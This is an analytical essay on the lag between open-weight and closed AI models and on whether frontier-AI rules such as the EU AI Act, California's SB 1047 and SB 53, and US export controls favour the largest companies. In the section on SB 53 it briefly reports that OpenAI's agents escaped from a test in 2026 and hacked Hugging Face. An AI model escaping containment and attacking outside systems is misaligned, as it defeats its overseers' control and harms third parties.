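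By 2026 Chinese companies made most of the leading open-weight models. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months on tests of long practical tasks such as programming and research. They conclude that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. But that conclusion rests on only three eras, which they defined themselves, and the measured lag depends on which closed model is used for comparison. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

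The tests may also favour coding, where open models do best. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June, took its title from a trend line that put the lag at zero on that date. Across the 18 benchmarks it covered, however, the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

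Aschenbrenner's forecast hasn't held up on these measures. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”...*, which criticizes forecasts that leave out open models, made the same point in 2025, when Epoch AI still estimated the lag at a year. The couple of years Aschenbrenner allowed ended in mid-2026, with open models about as far behind as before, or closer. He was right that the frontier would stay with a few American labs, but he underestimated how well developers with less money could follow. Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

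### What closes the gap

A simple model shows how much there is to explain. Suppose a leader spends its whole budget on reaching a new capability, and a follower has a fraction f of that budget. If the cost of the capability falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it costs 1/gᵗ of the original price, and the follower can afford it once that share has dropped to f. Solving for t gives:

lag in years = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

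Schmidhuber's hardware trend, in which computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, gives a yearly improvement factor, g, of about 1.58. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget waits five years to match the leader's result. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given result about sixfold each year. Multiplying the two yearly factors raises g to about 9.5 and shortens the wait to roughly one year.

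It is realistic, and perhaps generous, to assume that the follower has a tenth of the leader's computing budget. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined. The formula predicts a twelve-month lag with a tenth of the budget, but open-weight models trail by closer to four months. The follower would need almost half the leader's budget for the formula to give four months.

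Some of the discrepancy comes from the model's simplifications. It assumes the follower's budget stays fixed while costs fall, although everyone is buying more chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the follower's computing power grows at that rate and algorithms improve sixfold a year, the follower overcomes a tenfold disadvantage in about ten months. Other simplifications make the formula too optimistic. Training takes time (Epoch AI uses three months as an example), and a follower can't use an algorithm that the leader keeps secret. Costs also fall unevenly.

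R1 is a good example of the lag falling suddenly. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a tenth of the computation behind o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Since this compares computation rather than money, the formula ignores chip prices and counts only the sixfold yearly gain from algorithms. It predicts a wait of 15 months, more than three times what Raschka found. OpenAI had kept most details of o1 to itself, but other labs now knew that such a model was possible, and several built one within months.

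Methods also spread through published research and through researchers who change jobs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, well before anyone published a full equivalent. But Epoch AI doubts that copying alone can offset a tenfold disadvantage. The richer labs can read the open developers' papers too. Zhipu AI and MiniMax also still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy everything.

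Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, helps the follower more than the leader. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a range of smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distillation can require only about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its model Claude, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from it.

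Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the computation a follower needs by a factor of several. In the formula, a threefold saving shortens the one-year wait to about six months, and a fivefold saving shortens it to under four. Those results are close to the measured range, but "several" is loose enough to fit many lags, so the agreement only suggests that distillation could explain why the measured lag is shorter than a year. Distillation can't take a follower past the leader, and it depends on the leader selling access to its best model. It also doesn't replace the trial-and-error training that reasoning models need.

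Sometimes an open model catches up because its developer has a large budget, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B. According to Epoch AI's data, training it took nearly twice as much computation as training GPT-4. Meta then released the model for free.

### What a lag in months leaves out

Benchmark scores probably overstate the abilities of open models. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The newsletter Interconnects suspects that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear close behind the frontier, but it considers their models genuinely strong. Cloutier and colleagues scored Kimi K3 higher than Claude Fable 5 but kept using Fable for their own work, partly, they say, because Anthropic has better software around the model. When Epoch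 AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own office, the open-weight ones struggled even on well-defined tasks.

Measuring from public release dates also understates how long the leading labs have had a capability. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, reached Fable 5's score 175 days after that release. On that assumption, Anthropic had been at that level for more than nine months before an American open model reached it. Open developers also wait before releasing finished models, so the gap between the labs may be smaller.

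A four-month lag meant less in 2023 than it does now, because models improve faster. Cloutier and colleagues count 213 days between major closed releases in the first era and 51 in the current one. Llama 3.1 took 16 months to match GPT-4, which was a little over two release intervals at the first era's pace. Four months is also a little over two intervals at today's pace. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures ability by the length of task a model can complete, and finds open models about 4.4 months behind. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If it doubled twice as fast, the same lag would mean tasks three times as long.

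Something like this may already have happened in cybersecurity. AISI found that the lag had shortened, but in April 2026 it also saw some of the largest jumps in closed models' abilities since its testing began. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, even though it was probably the best open-weight model for such work when it came out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in reply to the 2025 critic that a year's lag would make open models irrelevant once AI was rapidly improving itself, though he said he wasn't confident about how that would play out.

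Mozilla's figures could support the opposite forecast, because the length of tasks that open models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. Doubleword's trend line is a reason for caution about such extrapolation. Epoch AI, by contrast, expects that new American data centres and limits on China's access to chips could widen the gap over the next two or three years. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

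All these projections depend on someone continuing to publish weights. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote an essay in favour of open models, but in April 2026 Meta released its Muse Spark model only as a service. Alibaba has shown signs of moving the same way. Baidu went from closed to open after R1, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026, when it was nearly six months behind the closed frontier. If the Chinese developers had stopped publishing by then, open models' lag would therefore have roughly doubled, even if everyone still knew how to build the same models.

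## Whether regulation has protected the largest companies

Schmidhuber's conclusion that restrictive rules protect the largest companies depends on how much the rules burden each kind of developer. By December 2026, the EU and three American states had laws governing the most capable AI models. These laws put few duties on small developers of open models, and the harshest intervention of the period hit Anthropic.

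### How a rule could entrench incumbents

Some compliance costs are the same for every company. Suppose testing, documentation and legal advice cost $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 20% for one that takes in $10 million. A developer that gives its model away may have no revenue from it.

Liability for what other people do with a model is harder on open developers than on companies that sell access. These companies earn more as use grows, so they can set money aside for claims. A developer who has published the weights earns nothing from an extra user and can't cut off one who misuses the model, so every download adds to the possible claims.

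Licences can exclude open developers altogether if they require a developer to monitor users, as the EU's 2023 draft would have done, or to be able to shut the model down everywhere. No open release could meet either condition.

Governance researchers who favour regulation have mostly answered by proposing narrow rules. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, wanted duties only for frontier models. A law can do this by covering only models trained with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold, or only companies above a certain size. Most open releases are then exempt. Training compute is a convenient measure because developers know it before release, and those who can afford a lot of it can probably also afford legal help. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million.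 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, favoured compute over other measures of cost but advised legislators to combine it with further criteria and keep it up to date.

### The EU's exemption

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Developers must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts open-source models from both kinds of documentation if the weights, the architecture and information on usage are public. This condition is less strict than the definition in LAION's letter, because the developer doesn't have to publish the training data itself.

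The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are open. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which puts it above the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, the basis of R1, has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. On compute alone, the heavier duties would apply to Meta's model but not to DeepSeek's.

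Most small open developers modify other people's models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For a large model, very few of them could afford that much compute.

The clearest effect on open releases was Meta's decision, announced in July 2024, to keep its upcoming multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its 2025 licence for Llama 4 gave EU-based companies no rights to the multimodal models. European developers lost access to a free model, much as LAION had feared. But Meta's main dispute with European regulators was about using people's posts as training data, which falls under data-protection law, so the episode is poor evidence about the AI Act.

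### A federal report and a vetoed bill

In July 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA published a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered. NTIA judged releases by their marginal risk and found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence and be ready to act on it. The report imposed no duties, so open developers remained as free as before.

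California's legislature went further that summer with SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the bill also put obligations on the auditors and on companies that supply computing power. *SB 1047* provided for a Board of Frontier Models and for a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027.

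The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that open developers would hold back if they had to answer for what others did with their models. The legislature partly met this objection in the final version of the bill. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, and anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a covered model took over responsibility for the result. Very large open releases, which at the time were mostly Meta's, would still have carried a legal risk that small ones did not.

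Eight Californian members of Congress intervened in the state debate, as Pho (2026) recounts in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection applies to the governance researchers' whole approach, since a rule that covered small models would also cover small developers. The bill never took effect, so predictions that it would harm open models remain untested.

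### California's law of 2025

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It kept the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added a revenue threshold of $500 million, up from the $100 million that a California State Assembly committee had proposed in July 2025 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Companies above both thresholds must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each frontier model they release. A developer that passes only the compute threshold must produce a simpler report. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill set no standard for these documents and required developers only to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

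SB 53 has no general exemption for open weights. Meta or Amazon would have to produce the same documents for a large open model as for a closed one. Both companies can comply, because publishing a safety framework doesn't require control over the people who download the model. A small open-model developer below the compute threshold has no obligations under these provisions.

The law has also required little of the largest companies. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, the state told Pho's outlet, Mission Local, that the incident fell below the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first one. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policies, and by that standard the missing report is a serious gap.

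AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier laws. Each additional definition of a covered developer creates legal work, which large companies can absorb more easily. Michigan's House Bill 4668, for example, would cover any company, regardless of compute, that had spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* recommends SB 53 as a possible common standard because of this burden.

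California may broaden its law, however. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If legislators applied the shutdown duty to open weights without an exception, they would in effect ban new open releases by the companies it covered. These are still recommendations, but they are closer to the rules LAION warned about than anything in SB 53.

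### Washington's controls on closed models

The federal government had already tried a rule that favoured open weights. In January 2025 Biden's Commerce Department put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

The US government then intervened much more forcefully. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers would show new frontier models to the government before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's closed models Mythos and Fable, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials. Anthropic had to withdraw the models and restored them on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited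 GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company can treat the framework as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same view in June. The government has not published the framework, and Conner (2026) points out in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers.

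In these cases the burden fell on two incumbents with closed models. The delays lasted 19 days for Anthropic and 12 for OpenAI, probably too short for either company to have lost many customers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese companies, which make most of the leading open-weight models. There is no sign that American open developers were hurt, but none had a model as capable as Fable, so the government had no occasion to treat one the same way.

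The legal tools also work better against closed models, which a company can withdraw within hours. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on published weights help only at certain chokepoints. Thorlin (2026) adds in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. In July, American and British officials tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, but its developer still published the weights.

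A secret licensing system could entrench a favoured company in the longer run. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family has invested. This would protect that company from the other incumbents as much as from open developers.

### Where to draw the line

All the statutory thresholds assume that the most capable models take the most computation to train. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification from Anthropic that this figure includes the training after the first stage,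 which SB 53 counts too. The numbers are therefore comparable with the law:

| Model | Training operations | EU line (10²⁵) | California line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (open) | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Most Claude models of 2026 (closed) | Under 10²⁶, often well under | Unknown | Below |

Most new Claude models thus fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic may still be covered, because training a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. A commenter on backslashN's post thinks Mythos and Fable may have crossed it. If so, the law requires a safety framework from Anthropic, but not a report on most of its models.

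Lowering the threshold would cover those models, but it would also cover smaller companies. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the chip prices assumed above, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. If computing keeps getting ten times cheaper every five years, as Schmidhuber expects, the same run will cost $1.4 million in the early 2030s. Sacks is therefore right that the bill would cover more companies over time.

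Sacks's comparison with the incumbents is less convincing. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. By Kaplan's figure, most Claude models exceed the cutoff by less than a factor of ten, if at all. Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ to exempt start-ups would therefore also exempt most of Anthropic's models.

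Better algorithms make a fixed computation threshold less useful. If they cut the computation needed for a given result sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations takes under 10²⁵ about 15 months later. A fixed threshold therefore misses more of the capabilities that worried legislators over time, even as cheaper chips bring more companies above it. California's technology department must review the definitions every year, but Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

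A revenue floor addresses the start-up problem, but it also exempts a developer with little revenue and a dangerous model. The legislators knew this, since the text of SB 53 in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models that are behind the frontier, may in the future pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

Regulators could instead measure what a model can do. Trump's order directed the national security agencies to build a benchmark of hacking ability, but the benchmark is classified, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. A small developer can't easily prepare for a secret test, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic talk to the agencies regularly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well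 a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but warns that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning, in which models learn much of their skill at science and programming.

A definition can also change as the best models improve, so that the regulator doesn't have to keep raising a numerical threshold. The Center for American Progress describes frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. An open model four months behind would never meet that definition, so its developer would never need a licence. But the model could give everyone the same abilities that had led the government to restrict a closed model four months earlier.

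### What the companies wanted

A company's motive for supporting a rule is poor evidence of the rule's effect. OpenAI may have hoped in 2023 that licences would keep competitors out, as Bryson suspected, but its proposal exempted less capable open projects, and Congress never adopted it. When California proposed binding duties in SB 1047, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed them, while Anthropic gave the amended bill cautious support. One might expect large companies seeking protection from smaller rivals to welcome the bill, though the opponents may have wanted a weaker federal law instead.

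There is better evidence that Altman wanted to hold competitors back by other means. On 1 October 2022 he emailed OpenAI's board that the company should soon release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026) reproduced it. It concerns competition, not regulation, so it doesn't show why Altman proposed licensing to the Senate seven months later, but it makes a commercial motive easier to believe. The email also shows that an incumbent can use an open model against smaller companies, since investors have less reason to fund a start-up whose product OpenAI gives away.

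Sacks thought Anthropic's draft bill covered too many companies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought it demanded too little and arguably made it harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. He wrote that it read as if business interests had won out over safety. Both complaints could be right, because light duties with a wide scope would burden Anthropic little and its smaller rivals proportionally more. After a backlash from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

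The incumbents don't all have the same interest in restricting open weights. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed about such restrictions in 2026, and their views had already differed a year earlier. In January 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and the company published gpt-oss that August. Amodei called open source a "red herring" in a July 2025 interview, arguing that what matters is how good a model is and that someone still has to pay to run it. Anthropic has kept Claude's weights closed. Whatever the two men believe about safety, a ban on open weights would therefore remove a line of OpenAI's products but none of Anthropic's.
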